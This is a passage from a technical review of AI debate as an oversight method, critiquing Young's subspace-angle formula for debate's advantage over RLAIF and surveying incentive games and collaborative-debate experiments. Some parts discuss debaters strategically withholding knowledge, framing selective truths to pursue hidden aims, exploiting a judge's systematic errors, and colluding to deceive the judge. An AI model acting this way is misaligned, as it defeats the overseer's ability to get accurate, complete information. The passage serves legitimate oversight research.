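In the example, the two planes together span all three dimensions, so the pooled space contains w, K_AB is 1, and Δ is about 0.057.

The general formula comes from separating what B adds from what A already has. Let A be the better model, so that K_A ≥ K_B. Each principal vector vᵢ of model B lies at an angle θᵢ to its partner uᵢ in model A. If θᵢ is 0°, the two vectors coincide and vᵢ adds nothing. Otherwise one can subtract the part of vᵢ that lies along uᵢ and rescale what is left to length 1:

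ṽᵢ = (vᵢ − cos θᵢ · uᵢ) / sin θᵢ.

Young calls these the private directions. They are perpendicular to everything in V_A and to one another, because principal vectors from different pairs are perpendicular. The vectors uᵢ and ṽᵢ therefore serve as a set of axes for the pooled space, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

K_AB² = K_A² + η², where η² = Σ ⟨w, ṽᵢ⟩² over all i with θᵢ > 0.

The quantity η is the *private information value*, the length of the part of w that only B's private directions capture. Subtracting K_A from both models' pooled score yields Young's main result:

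Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A.

Model B's only private direction in the example is e₃, so η = 1/3. The formula gives √(8/9 + 1/9) − 0.943, which is 0.057 again. The legal knowledge has length 0.333 along its own axis but raises the best score by only about a sixth of that, because perpendicular lengths combine by adding their squares and taking the square root.

Multiplying and dividing by K_AB + K_A puts the formula in another form, Δ = η² / (K_AB + K_A). Since K_AB is at least K_A and at most K_A + η, it follows that

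η² / (2K_A + η) ≤ Δ ≤ η.

If η is much smaller than K_A, the advantage is close to η²/(2K_A). In this quadratic range, halving the private information cuts the advantage to a quarter, and Young thinks adding a second model is unlikely to be worthwhile. If η is much larger than K_A, the advantage is close to η. He calls debate essential in this linear range because a single model would miss most of the available score.

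Young's definition compares debate with the better model, so the advantage is positive only if each model has relevant knowledge that the other lacks. Suppose the judge cares about general knowledge and law but not medicine, with w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Model A alone scores 0.6, while model B alone scores 1, which is also the pooled score, so the advantage is zero. Young lists one-sided private knowledge as a case with a positive advantage, but under his definition the advantage there is zero, because the informed model already has everything the judge wants and debate improves only on the other model.

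The definition also assumes someone knows which model is better. An overseer who picked one of these two at random would average 0.8, and a debate that reached the pooled optimum would add 0.2. Δ doesn't include this gain, which comes from finding out which model to trust.

### Identical subspaces and RLAIF

If V_A and V_B are the same, every principal angle is 0° and there are no private directions. Then η and Δ are both zero, and the best score from two models equals the best score from one. Young interprets this to mean that debate between identical models is equivalent to RLAIF, because a model that scores its own output against a constitution is in effect debating itself for one round, and a longer debate against a copy cannot do better. He applies this to self-play, which Irving and colleagues recommended for matching the debaters' strength. In his framework, self-play removes debate's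 advantage because both debaters have the same weights.

Young extends the equivalence from scores to outputs. If one output has the highest score, both methods select it. If several tie, both choose among them in proportion to how probable each was before training. Young suggests that when the models differ, debate may also bring out knowledge that separates the tied outputs, which he counts as an independent source of value. But outputs that tie under K are equally good by the formula's only standard, so choosing between them cannot increase Δ.

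The "same-corpus equivalence" result is narrower than its name suggests. It assumes that the two models' subspaces are identical, but training on identical data does not guarantee this. Young lists randomness in training runs among the causes of nonzero angles between subspaces. The assumption is certain to hold only when the two models are copies of one model.

The result also concerns the best score available in V_A, which a trained model may not reach. In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) asks how a model can improve by learning from its own judgements without new information. He hypothesizes that pretraining leaves a model with directions that encode human values, but that the model makes little use of them in its ordinary writing. On this account, a constitution in the prompt leads the model to use those directions in its judgements, and training on the judgements leads it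 to use them in its writing.

In his two-dimensional illustration, the true safety direction is (1, 0) and the direction the model follows when writing is (0.1, 0.995), which has a cosine of 0.1 with safety. The constitution activates the direction (0.95, 0.31), which has a cosine of 0.95 with safety. RLAIF adds the constitution's direction to the model's own, and with equal weights the cosine rises to 0.63. Heavier training would bring it closer to 0.95 but no higher, even though the model's space contains the true safety direction.

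Two copies of a model therefore have the same ceiling as one copy, but a debate between them could still bring out more of what the model knows than a round of self-judgement does. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues used self-play and still beat plain RLAIF. Their judge made mistakes, while the formula assumes a judge that doesn't, so the result doesn't contradict the formula. But it is evidence against using the formula to predict that self-play is useless.

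Theorists of multi-agent discussion have reached a similar result with a different method. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two models from 2025. Choi and colleagues model identical agents who all read one another's answers and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Discussion may change how varied their answers are, but the expected correctness of those answers stays the same from round to round. Hu and colleagues model agents who infer an underlying concept from one another's responses, and prove that discussion beats a majority vote under certain conditions. Neither model includes a judge who rewards one agent for exposing another's error.

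### How the advantage changes with the angle

Young's simplest case with differing models is symmetric. All k principal angles equal θ, and w has the same inner product α with every principal vector of both models. Then K_A = α√k. The inner product of w with each private direction is α(1 − cos θ)/sin θ, which equals α tan(θ/2), so η = K_A tan(θ/2). Putting this into the formula gives

Δ = K_A (√(1 + tan²(θ/2)) − 1) = K_A (sec(θ/2) − 1).

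Young's paper gives the expression for η and the two approximations. The last step and the figures below follow directly from his formula but are not in the paper.

| Angle between the models | η as a share of K_A | Δ as a share of K_A | Quadratic approximation | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 26.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 26.8% |
| 60° | 57.7% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 57.7% |
| 90° | 100% | 41.4% | 50% | 100% |

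These numbers contradict Young's statement that the advantage "grows without bound" as the angles approach 90°. At 90° the tangent of half the angle is 1, so the advantage reaches only 41.4% of what one model achieves alone. The advantage has to be bounded because w has length 1 and no score can exceed that. The statement may come from misreading tan(θ/2) as tan θ, which does grow without bound near 90°.

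The table also shows that the symmetric case never enters the linear range. Even at 90°, the quadratic approximation is much closer to the true figure than the linear approximation Young gives for large angles.

With K_A fixed above zero, Δ is a smooth function of η. It grows as the square of η near η = 0 and in proportion to η when η is very large. The change between these ranges is gradual, although Young calls it a phase transition, a term that suggests a sudden change. At η = K_A, where he places the transition, a 1% increase in η raises Δ by about 1.7%, between the 2% of the quadratic range and the 1% of the linear one.

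### Why the angle alone does not fix the advantage

Outside the symmetric case, the advantage depends on where w lies as well as on the angle between the models. For example, if each model has a single direction, the two models are represented by two different lines through the origin. If w lies in the plane spanned by these lines, the pooled score is always 1, so the advantage is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between w and the nearer line. These figures, too, are calculated from the formula and do not appear in Young's paper.

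| Angle between the lines | Angles from w to the two lines | K_A | η | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 45° and 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 60° | 30° and 30° | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.134 |
| 60° | 0° and 60° | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 55° and 60° | 0.574 | 0.819 | 0.426 |
| 1° | 59° and 60° | 0.515 | 0.857 | 0.485 |

Debate's advantage is more than three times as large for the models 5° apart as for the models 60° apart with w midway between them. If the angle between the lines shrinks further while w stays 60° from the farther line, the advantage approaches 0.5. At exactly 0° the advantage drops to zero, because the two lines coincide and no longer span a plane.

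The jump occurs because the pooled space is defined to include weighted sums with weights of any size. Two lines span the same plane whether they are 60° or 1° apart, but producing w takes much larger weights when they are close together. When the lines are 60° apart with w midway, w is 0.58 times one unit vector plus 0.58 times the other, so the best output is a simple blend of the two models' outputs. When they are 5° apart, w is 9.9 times one model's vector minus 9.4 times the other's. The pooled optimum is then mostly the small difference between two nearly identical outputs, magnified about tenfold along with any errors in them. At 1° the weights are close to 50.

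A debate could hardly do that. A judge who could only blend the two outputs with positive weights would gain nothing in the 5° case, because the best blend is the output nearer to w, but would gain the full 0.134 in the 60° case. Large advantages at tiny angles are best ignored in practice, though the formula doesn't rule them out.

These cases also show that the linear range requires models that nearly coincide in at least one direction, whereas Young associates it with models that know very different things. If two lines are θ apart and w lies in their plane, the nearer line is at most 90° − θ/2 from w, so η can be at most cot(θ/2) times K_A. That limit is 1 for perpendicular lines. For η to be ten times K_A, the lines must lie within about 11° of each other. In higher dimensions the same limit holds with the smallest nonzero principal angle in place of θ. Models whose subspaces are fully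 perpendicular can therefore never gain more than 41.4% over the better of the two.

Keeping too many directions distorts the advantage as well as the angles. Two unrelated 2,500-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space almost always span the whole space together. The pooled score is then 1 for every w, regardless of the models' knowledge.

Near-parallel directions again cause problems in Young's extension to more than two debaters. He adds the models one at a time, and ηⱼ is the relevant length that model j contributes beyond the models before it. The squared pooled score is then the first model's squared score plus the sum of the ηⱼ². These squares cannot add up to more than 1. Young states that returns diminish if one always adds the model with the largest ηⱼ next, and he derives a stopping rule for when each debater has a cost.

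His proof covers the case in which every added model has the same η, but the general statement is false. In one counterexample, w = (0.5, 0, 0.866) and the first model covers e₁, which gives it a score of 0.5. Two other models cover lines in the plane of e₂ and e₃, at 80° and 85° from e₃. Adding the better of these raises the score by only 0.022, but adding the other then raises it by 0.478, so stopping after the small gain would miss the large one.

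### Linear scoring and a common space

Young defends linear scoring partly because it is a standard assumption in research on representations. His more substantial argument is that a smooth scoring function is approximately linear near any particular output, so the formula can describe small improvements around that output. He accepts that a constitution for a helpful, harmless and honest model involves thresholds and combinations of criteria that a single inner product can't capture. To address this, he proposes using several preference directions and calculating an advantage for each.

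Young's companion paper works out when the approximation holds for RLAIF. If a smooth function replaces the linear score, and the model's vectors follow a normal distribution, the function's average slope can serve as the value direction. This works poorly when the slope varies a lot between outputs, and it fails for qualities that people want in moderation, such as assertiveness, formality or detail. Young calls this a genuine limitation.

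The same problem affects the debate formula. Suppose w measures detail, one model captures 0.6 of it, and both models together capture all of it. The linear formula gives an advantage of 0.4. But if the judge wants a level of 0.5, the first model can already supply exactly that, so debate adds nothing.

The linear formula can also understate debate's advantage when the judge needs two criteria met together. In one construction, Young replaces the linear score with the smaller of two features, each of which only one model can supply. Neither model can score above zero alone, but an output that combines both features equally scores 0.707, so the advantage is 0.707. With a linear score that weighs the two features equally, it would be 0.293. Young maintains that his qualitative conclusion, that the advantage depends on the angles between the models and the preference, holds without linearity.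 These examples support the weaker claim that the angles matter but the shape of the judge's preferences can matter as much.

Researchers have begun to test whether models represent priorities additively. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) examines whether the priorities between a constitution's clauses correspond to scores in a model's activations that stay consistent across conflicts. It uses the scores to predict responses left out of the fitting, and also tests them by altering the activations. A positive result would make a linear score more plausible inside one model, but Young's formula also requires the judge's preferences to form a single direction in a space that two models share.

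Young defends the common space by pointing to models fine-tuned from one base. He expects the angles between them to be near zero for general knowledge and large in the fields where their training differed. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) measured principal angles between separately fine-tuned translation models. For each layer, it averaged the activations over the words of the translation, kept the directions in which these averages varied most, and took the median principal angle between two models' directions.

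The models used largely the same neurons, but their main directions in the upper layers diverged substantially. So even closely related models can be far apart by this measure. The median angle can't show whether the divergence would matter to a judge, because it is calculated without a preference direction. To apply Young's formula, a researcher would also need to estimate w, and a small error in w could change the result greatly when the angles are small.

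### Pooling, equilibrium play and a perfect judge

Young writes that at equilibrium, debate can access any output representable in "either model's subspace". Taken literally, this describes the union of the two subspaces, meaning outputs that A or B could produce alone. The best score in the union is the better model's score, so Δ would always be zero. The formula uses the sum of the subspaces, which also contains outputs that neither model could produce alone. The whole advantage comes from these combined outputs, so Young's result depends on debaters or a judge constructing them. He examines withholding and failed coordination separately, but the formula assumes successful pooling.

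Experiments on multi-agent discussion suggest that discussion does not automatically combine the models' knowledge. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) varied the prompts and sampling settings of a panel of models on 262 hard mathematics problems. Before any discussion, at least one member of the varied panel had the right answer on 69.97% of problems, compared with 67.81% for a uniform panel. After discussion, the varied panel's majority answer was right on at most 63.74% of problems, compared with 67.94% for the uniform panel. As the varied panel's members converged, the share of problems on which at least one member had the right answer fell by 4.45 percentage points.

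The opposite failure also occurs. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members of a discussion finished with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Instructing one member to oppose the other increased verbal disagreement but rarely produced a new position. Neither study had a judge choose between the debaters, and a judge can use an argument that doesn't persuade the opponent. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about Young's premise, but they are a reason not to assume that participants combine their knowledge by exchanging messages.

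Young also assumes that both debaters play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. He says that training may not find such strategies, so Δ describes "the ceiling of debate's value, not its floor". But he also allows that a model may form new associations while reading its opponent's arguments. Its subspace would then grow during the debate, and debate's advantage could exceed the value the formula gives.

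A later theoretical paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), studies how debaters learn to play when they don't know how the judge decides, which earlier theory usually assumes they do. In one example, the same question is debated repeatedly, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the opponent replies, while with the other the verdict depends on the reply.

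The proposer doesn't know which answer is true or which argument is decisive, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. With probability 1/4 it starts with the false answer and the indecisive argument. A competent opponent would refute this immediately, but an opponent trained only to minimise its worst-case losses might not. In the worst case, the proposer has an unanswerable argument every round, so the opponent loses whatever it does, and all its strategies count as equally good, including conceding every time. If it always concedes, the false answer wins forever, and over many repetitions the debaters give a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time on average.

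Lechner and colleagues fix this example by penalising the opponent only for losses it could have avoided, which reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however many rounds follow. But they also construct a case where opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even with the improved objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. A good equilibrium may therefore exist even when the debaters' incentives don't lead them to it.

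Another line of work designs protocols that require less of the players. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The earlier prover-estimator protocol guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and the right reply could depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn because the debater need not anticipate its opponent. This weakens the objection to assuming that debaters play well, but only for protocols built this way. The new protocol also guarantees honest answers, which is different from combining two models' private knowledge into a better answer.

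The formula assumes that the judge scores every output perfectly, which is the premise furthest from debate's original purpose. Young acknowledges that real judges make mistakes and can be manipulated. He expects this to matter when the models know different things, because a judge might fail to recognise a better output that only one debater knew about or that the debaters had assembled together. When the models have the same knowledge, he considers noise in the judgements irrelevant, since debate and RLAIF reach the same result anyway.

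That last claim holds only if the errors are random and average out. A single model can learn to exploit systematic errors, which an opponent might expose. Even a few errors by the judge can lead to many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues consider problems on which the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts at the worst possible moments, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess except when an error corrupts it, k errors add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. Errors can do more harm in debate because debaters never see the correct answer, only the judge's verdict on the argument they made.

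Because the formula assumes a perfect judge, it also leaves out any help that debate gives the judge in evaluating answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who cannot recognise a good answer without help, whereas Young's judge recognises one immediately and only needs a model to produce it. K_A, η and Δ describe the outputs on offer, not how well the judge can tell a sound argument from a misleading one. If two copies of a model helped a confused judge find the factors of 2,047, the formula would not count this as an advantage, because a perfect judge would never have accepted "prime". Young suggests that a fuller analysis would include the judge's quality alongside the difference between the models.

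## Whether rival debaters will combine what each knows

The formula for Δ assumes that the judge receives the best output the two models' pooled knowledge allows. But training rewards each debater for winning, and a debater may be able to win without sharing what it knows. Young approaches this problem by sorting debates into three cases, based on which model has the knowledge the judge wants.

### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

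In the earlier example, the medical model A covers e₁ (general knowledge) and e₂ (medicine), and the legal model B covers e₁ and e₃ (law). Either model can rewrite a patient's leaflet in plain language, so the knowledge needed is *shared*. Whether a clinic may email test results to a patient's employer depends on privacy law, which only model B knows, so that knowledge is *one-sided*. A consent form for surgery has to describe the risks accurately and satisfy the law, so it needs both models. Young calls this case *compositional*.

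He gives the shared case an advantage of zero and the other two cases a positive advantage. His proof for the one-sided case uses these subspaces with w = (0, 0.707, 0.707), so the judge cares equally about medicine and law. Model A's best output is pure medicine and Model B's is pure law, and each scores 0.707. A combination of the two scores 1, so the advantage, Δ, is 0.293.

Each model has private knowledge that the judge wants, so this example isn't one-sided. Young also states that model A reveals the best output at equilibrium, but A can't do this because half of that output is law, which lies outside A's subspace. Model A can argue for e₂ and model B for e₃, but somebody still has to combine them.

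A different example wouldn't repair the proof. Suppose every principal angle is 0° or 90°. The pooled space then has perpendicular axes, each covered by both models, by A alone or by B alone. If only B holds relevant private knowledge, w has no component along the axes that only A covers. The other axes all lie in V_B, so K_AB = K_B and Δ = 0. The result also holds at other angles if one defines A's private directions in the same way as B's, because K_AB² also equals K_B² plus the square of what A's private directions capture, which is zero in this case.

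With a linear score, every positive advantage is compositional, so the debaters' willingness to combine their knowledge matters much more than Young's three-way division suggests.

Debate can still help a judge in the one-sided case if the judge doesn't know which model to trust. Model A may give a confident wrong answer about the emailed test results. Model B can win by citing the privacy rule, which A can't rebut, so the incentive to win gives B a reason to share what it knows.

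Debate may not bring out everything the models know. In the earlier case, model A can score at most 0.6 and model B can score 1. If the judge only names a winner, B wins with any score above 0.6 and gains nothing by scoring higher. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a related problem, in which debaters who say only true things can still pursue hidden aims by choosing which truths to disclose and how to frame and order them. They can do this without making the verdict wrong, so a record of correct verdicts is weak evidence that the debaters told the judge everything useful.

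### An output that neither model can write alone

Young's compositional example is the one in which the score is the smaller of two features:

K(y) = min(⟨h(y), e₁⟩, ⟨h(y), e₃⟩).

The axes are redefined here so that model A covers e₁ and e₂, model B covers e₃ and e₄, and they share nothing. Let e₁ stand for medical accuracy and e₃ for legal validity. A consent form's score is the smaller of its medical and legal components, so a form that is accurate but legally void scores min(1, 0) = 0. An equal mixture of medicine and law reaches the maximum of 0.707. Adding a token legal paragraph helps only a little, since a form with 0.954 units of medicine and 0.3 of law scores 0.3.

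In Young's protocol, model A drafts the medical part, model B reads the draft and adds the legal part, and the judge scores the result. This proves that some exchange between the models can produce the form. But the exchange has no winner, so it doesn't show that rivals would combine what they know in this way.

Suppose the judge instead rewards the debater whose own latest output scores higher. If A drafts the medical part properly, B adds the law and wins by 0.707 to 0. If A leaves the medicine out, B has nothing to build on and they tie at 0, so A has an incentive to leave it out. Giving A another turn lets it copy B's legal clauses and tie at 0.707, but a debater rewarded only for winning gains no more from that tie than from a tie at 0. In a zero-sum game, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the pair gains nothing overall from a better joint output.

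*Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) presents an economic model in which two rivals exchange ideas honestly because each can produce a new idea only after hearing the other's previous one. Debaters in the compositional case also need each other's material. But Stein's mechanism works only if each player values its own next idea. A debater making its last speech has no next idea, and one rewarded only for winning gains little from an idea that helps its opponent equally.

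### How strong the incentive to win can be

Young analyses the conflict with a small game. Model A moves first and either shares its private knowledge or competes by arguing for its own position at the expense of the joint output. Model B sees A's choice and then makes its own. Each debater's payoff is the score of the joint output, plus a bonus λ if it competed.

He writes R for the score when both share, P when both compete and S when only one shares, with R > P > S. For example, R could be 1, P 0.7 and S 0.2. P is then close to the 0.707 that either specialist reached alone under the linear score. S is low because it represents a form in which one author leaves room for a section that the other never writes.

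| Model A | Model B | Joint score | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares | Competes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + λ |
| Competes | Shares | 0.2 | 0.2 + λ | 0.2 |
| Competes | Competes | 0.7 | 0.7 + λ | 0.7 + λ |

Backward induction starts with B, the last mover. If A has competed, B gets 0.7 + λ by competing and 0.2 by sharing, so it competes. If A has shared, B gets 1 by sharing and 0.2 + λ by competing, so it shares as long as λ is below 0.8.

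Model A predicts B's response before choosing. When λ is below 0.8, B shares if A shares, which gives A a payoff of 1. Competing gives A 0.7 + λ, so A shares only if λ is below 0.3, which is Young's threshold, λ* = R − P. At λ = 0.5, B would share if A did, but A competes and the joint score is 0.7. Above 0.8, B would exploit A if A shared, which gives A another reason to compete.

If P is the score that the better model reaches alone, the threshold equals Δ, so the smaller the advantage of debate, the smaller the bonus that would end cooperation. For two models 30° apart in Young's symmetric case, Δ is about 3.5% of the score one model reaches alone, so a bonus of 4% would stop them from combining their knowledge.

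The main objection is to the payoffs. When λ is 0, the two debaters have the same objective. When λ is 0.5, each gets a payoff of 1.2 by competing and would have got 1 by sharing. Competing therefore leaves only the judge worse off, and the debaters have coordinated successfully, although Young calls this a coordination failure. In a zero-sum debate, the judge can't reward both debaters for winning.

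The threshold changes if the bonus becomes zero-sum, so that a debater gains λ when it competes and loses λ when its opponent does. If both compete, the bonuses cancel and each gets 0.7. Model B still responds to sharing with sharing while λ is below 0.8. Model A now gets 1 from sharing and 0.7 from competing, so it shares up to 0.8 as well. If the payoffs include only the zero-sum bonus and not the joint score, both models compete at any positive λ, and the threshold is zero. This version is the closest to the game proposed by Irving and colleagues, in which each agent tries only to win.

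Young's game also assumes that competing earns the bonus. A judge who could see what each debater contributed might favour the one that shared more, which would give debaters an incentive to share instead. Young claims only that games with such a threshold exist, which is true. The figure of 0.3 can't be used to predict how real debaters would behave until someone measures what their judge rewards.

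*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies how AI agents with different goals compete while talking to a user over several rounds. According to the summary in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), this competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned agent if the user's utility lies roughly in the *convex hull* of the agents' utilities, meaning it is close to some weighted average of them. For example, a hospital that values medicine and law equally meets this condition if one agent cares only about medicine and the other only about law.

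Debaters assigned to opposite answers don't meet this condition. One is rewarded for a "yes" verdict and the other for a "no", whatever the facts are, so no average of their objectives favours the true verdict. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't prove that debate fails. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a market in which agents compete for each user separately and must reveal full information to win that user. Both results concern agents whose objectives depend on what the user finally does or chooses, whereas a debater rewarded for the verdict has a much narrower objective.

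### Revelation over several rounds

So far the models' subspaces have stayed fixed. Young also considers a debate in which model A learns from model B. In each round, B reveals one direction d of its private knowledge and A adds it to its own subspace. The pooled space doesn't change, because d already belonged to it, so K_AB stays the same. Model A's best score rises and the remaining private information falls:

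new K_A² = K_A² + ⟨w, d⟩², and new η² = η² − ⟨w, d⟩².

For example, let w have a component of 0.8 along medicine and 0.3 along each of four legal topics. Then K_A is 0.8, η is 0.6 and the pooled score is 1. If B explains one topic per round, A's best score rises to 0.854, 0.906, 0.954 and then 1. If the relevant law is mostly in one topic, with components of 0.58, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, A's best score reaches 0.988 after the first round.

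Young therefore predicts that the number of useful rounds depends on how many private directions matter to the judge. Models fine-tuned from the same base should need only short debates, because fine-tuning usually changes a model in relatively few directions. Models with different pretraining data might benefit from longer debates.

The prediction doesn't follow from the model as Young defines it. He has B reveal whichever direction is most aligned with w, and that direction may mix several topics. An equal mixture of the four legal topics has an inner product of 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 with w, which is all of η, so model A reaches a score of 1 after one round. This holds in general, because the direction in a subspace closest to w is always w's projection onto that subspace. More than one round is useful only if we add a limit, such as one topic per speech. Such a limit is plausible when speeches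 are short, but Young doesn't include one.

(The process also requires B's subspace to contain directions perpendicular to all of A's, which happens only when some principal angles are 90°. At smaller angles, B would have to reveal a direction that A partly knows, and A would keep the new part.)

Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttal rounds from their debates made no measurable difference to the judge. This result fits the one-round version, but also Young's prediction if the models had few private directions that mattered.

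A rival may not reveal its most relevant knowledge. Young measures its openness with the *revelation rate*,

γ = ⟨w, d⟩² / (the largest value of ⟨w, d⟩² that B could have revealed).

A rate of γ = 1 means B reveals the most useful direction it has, and γ = 0 means it reveals only things irrelevant to the judge. Young shows that if γ stays above some positive minimum, η shrinks to zero within a number of rounds proportional to m/γ, where m is the number of private directions. Under his definition, B could reveal at most η², so each round multiplies η² by 1 − γ, whatever m is. In the example with four legal topics, A's score rises from 0.8 to 0.906, 0.954 and then 0.977 over three rounds if γ = 0.5, but only to 0.859 if γ = 0.1.

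Young connects this to the game by suggesting that γ is close to 1 when λ is below the threshold and drops towards 0 above it. He doesn't derive this, and the game, which has one exchange and two possible moves, doesn't determine how much a debater reveals per round. Another problem is that K_A tracks what the opponent learns, while a debater wants to convince the judge and would rather keep its opponent ignorant. Both read the same transcript, so B can't inform the judge without informing A, but it can hold its best point back until its last speech, when A can no longer reply.

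### Adding more debaters

With the same numbers, Young's theory implies that each specialist added to a debate raises the pooled score by less than the one before. Suppose four legal specialists, each knowing one of the four topics, join model A one after another. The pooled score rises by 0.054, then 0.051, 0.048 and 0.046. Each specialist adds the same amount of private information, η = 0.3, but a perpendicular component of fixed size adds less length to a longer vector.

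If each extra debater costs c, Young's rule is to stop adding debaters once the pooled score reaches η²/(2c). At a cost of 0.05, the limit is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. Two specialists bring the score to 0.906, so a third should not be added. It would raise the score by only 0.048, less than its cost. The rule uses the approximation for small η. The exact limit, (η² − c²)/(2c), is 0.875 and leads to the same decision.

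The rule can fail unless every candidate brings the same η, as the earlier counterexample shows. Diminishing returns do hold if every model's knowledge is drawn from one list of perpendicular topics, because each new debater leaves fewer topics for the others to contribute. The calculation also assumes that all the debaters share everything they know, but Young's game about whether they would has only two players.

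### Collaborative debate

Young concludes that combining knowledge may require weaker adversarial incentives, or cooperation instead of rivalry, and points to an experiment with cooperative debaters. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) asked two models whether a response written by GPT-4 or Llama 2 contained an error. If the models agreed, their answer stood. Otherwise, they debated for two rounds before a judge, which was another instance of one of the two models.

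In the competitive version, each debater tried to win. In the collaborative version, each was instructed to add what the other had missed and accept the other's valid points. Each also had to state its confidence, name a possible weakness in its own argument and provide quotations, which a program checked against the text. The debaters still defended assigned answers, and neither version involved training. Removing the quotations, confidence statements and self-criticism made little difference, so the instruction to collaborate seems to have mattered most.

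With GPT-4o-mini as judge and first debater, and Llama 3.1 70B as second debater, collaborative debate averaged 86.3 on GPT-4's responses, competitive debate 57.3 and GPT-4o-mini alone 82.2. These are F2 scores. F2 resembles F1 but counts a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP),

where TP is the number of errors caught, FN errors missed and FP false alarms. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a judge who flagged every response would score about 89 and beat all three methods.

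The paper reports F1 and F2 scores precisely enough to recover the underlying counts for two of the three tasks: checking generated mathematics problems and checking claims about whether a question is answerable. Each task had 140 responses, 87 of them with errors. The counts and Matthews correlations (MCC) below come from that calculation and do not appear in the paper.

| Task | Method | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms, of 53 | F2 | MCC |
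|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Competitive debate | 57 | 27 | 66.0 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics | Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 | 90.1 | 0.25 |
| Answerability | GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 39 | 74.7 | 0.05 |
| Answerability | Competitive debate | 34 | 14 | 42.9 | 0.13 |
| Answerability | Collaborative debate | 78 | 42 | 83.3 | 0.14 |
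| Either | Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 0 |

On mathematics, collaborative debate flagged 135 of the 140 responses, including every flawed one and 48 of the 53 sound ones. It was no better than the single model at telling sound responses from flawed ones. On answerability, its F2 score was almost twice that of competitive debate, but their Matthews correlations were nearly equal. Much of the F2 gap arises because competitive debate let more responses pass. Someone who strongly wants to avoid missing an error may reasonably prefer collaborative debate, but the scores don't show that collaboration made the judge much more discerning.

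How much competing lowered the score also depended on the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B took over as judge and first debater, the score for competitive debate rose to 80.2, while collaborative debate stayed at 86.3. When both debaters were GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate averaged 80.9, slightly below the single model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method needs different models, which fits the idea that two copies of the same model have little knowledge to combine.

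They also offer a proof that competitive debate gives the judge nothing beyond the debaters' opening explanations, whereas collaboration can help. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a debater defending the wrong answer can match its opponent so well that the transcript carries no further information about the truth. This amounts to denying that lies are harder to sustain than to refute. The proof also compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibrium of collaboration.

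*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate, in which each model defended its original answer, with *disagreement resolution*, in which the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could adopt each other's answers. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. A weaker judge read each exchange and chose an answer. Averaged over 12 combinations of questions, models and judges, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% with double consultancy, and 49.2% after debate.

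Since one of the two answers was always right, 49.2% is about what a judge would get by guessing. Collaboration's 62.1% is lower than the 64.6% a judge would have averaged on these questions by always siding with the stronger model of each pair. Collaboration did better than that rule for only one of the two pairs, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% to 64.9%), and did worse for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% to 64.4%).

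Neither experiment really tests whether debaters will combine what each knows to reach an answer that neither could have given alone. Whenever the models disagreed, one of them already had the right answer, so the task was only to find out which.

Removing rivalry has a drawback that these experiments were not designed to measure. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with labelled errors, describes the hope behind debate as agents racing to point out flaws in each other's reasoning. Cooperating models have less incentive to search for such flaws. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it provided almost no check when both models settled on the wrong answer. This was not rare, as 36.1% of GPT-4o's recorded decisions were moves from the right answer to the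 wrong one. In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, two models that make the same mistake at the start never discuss it.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a dishonest model would harm debate and disagreement resolution about equally, which seems doubtful because debate at least rewards the other model for exposing the dishonest one. But this protects the judge only while the models are really competing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

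Cooperation also loses its advantage over debate as the judge improves. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points at the two higher levels of judge ability. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from the conflict itself.

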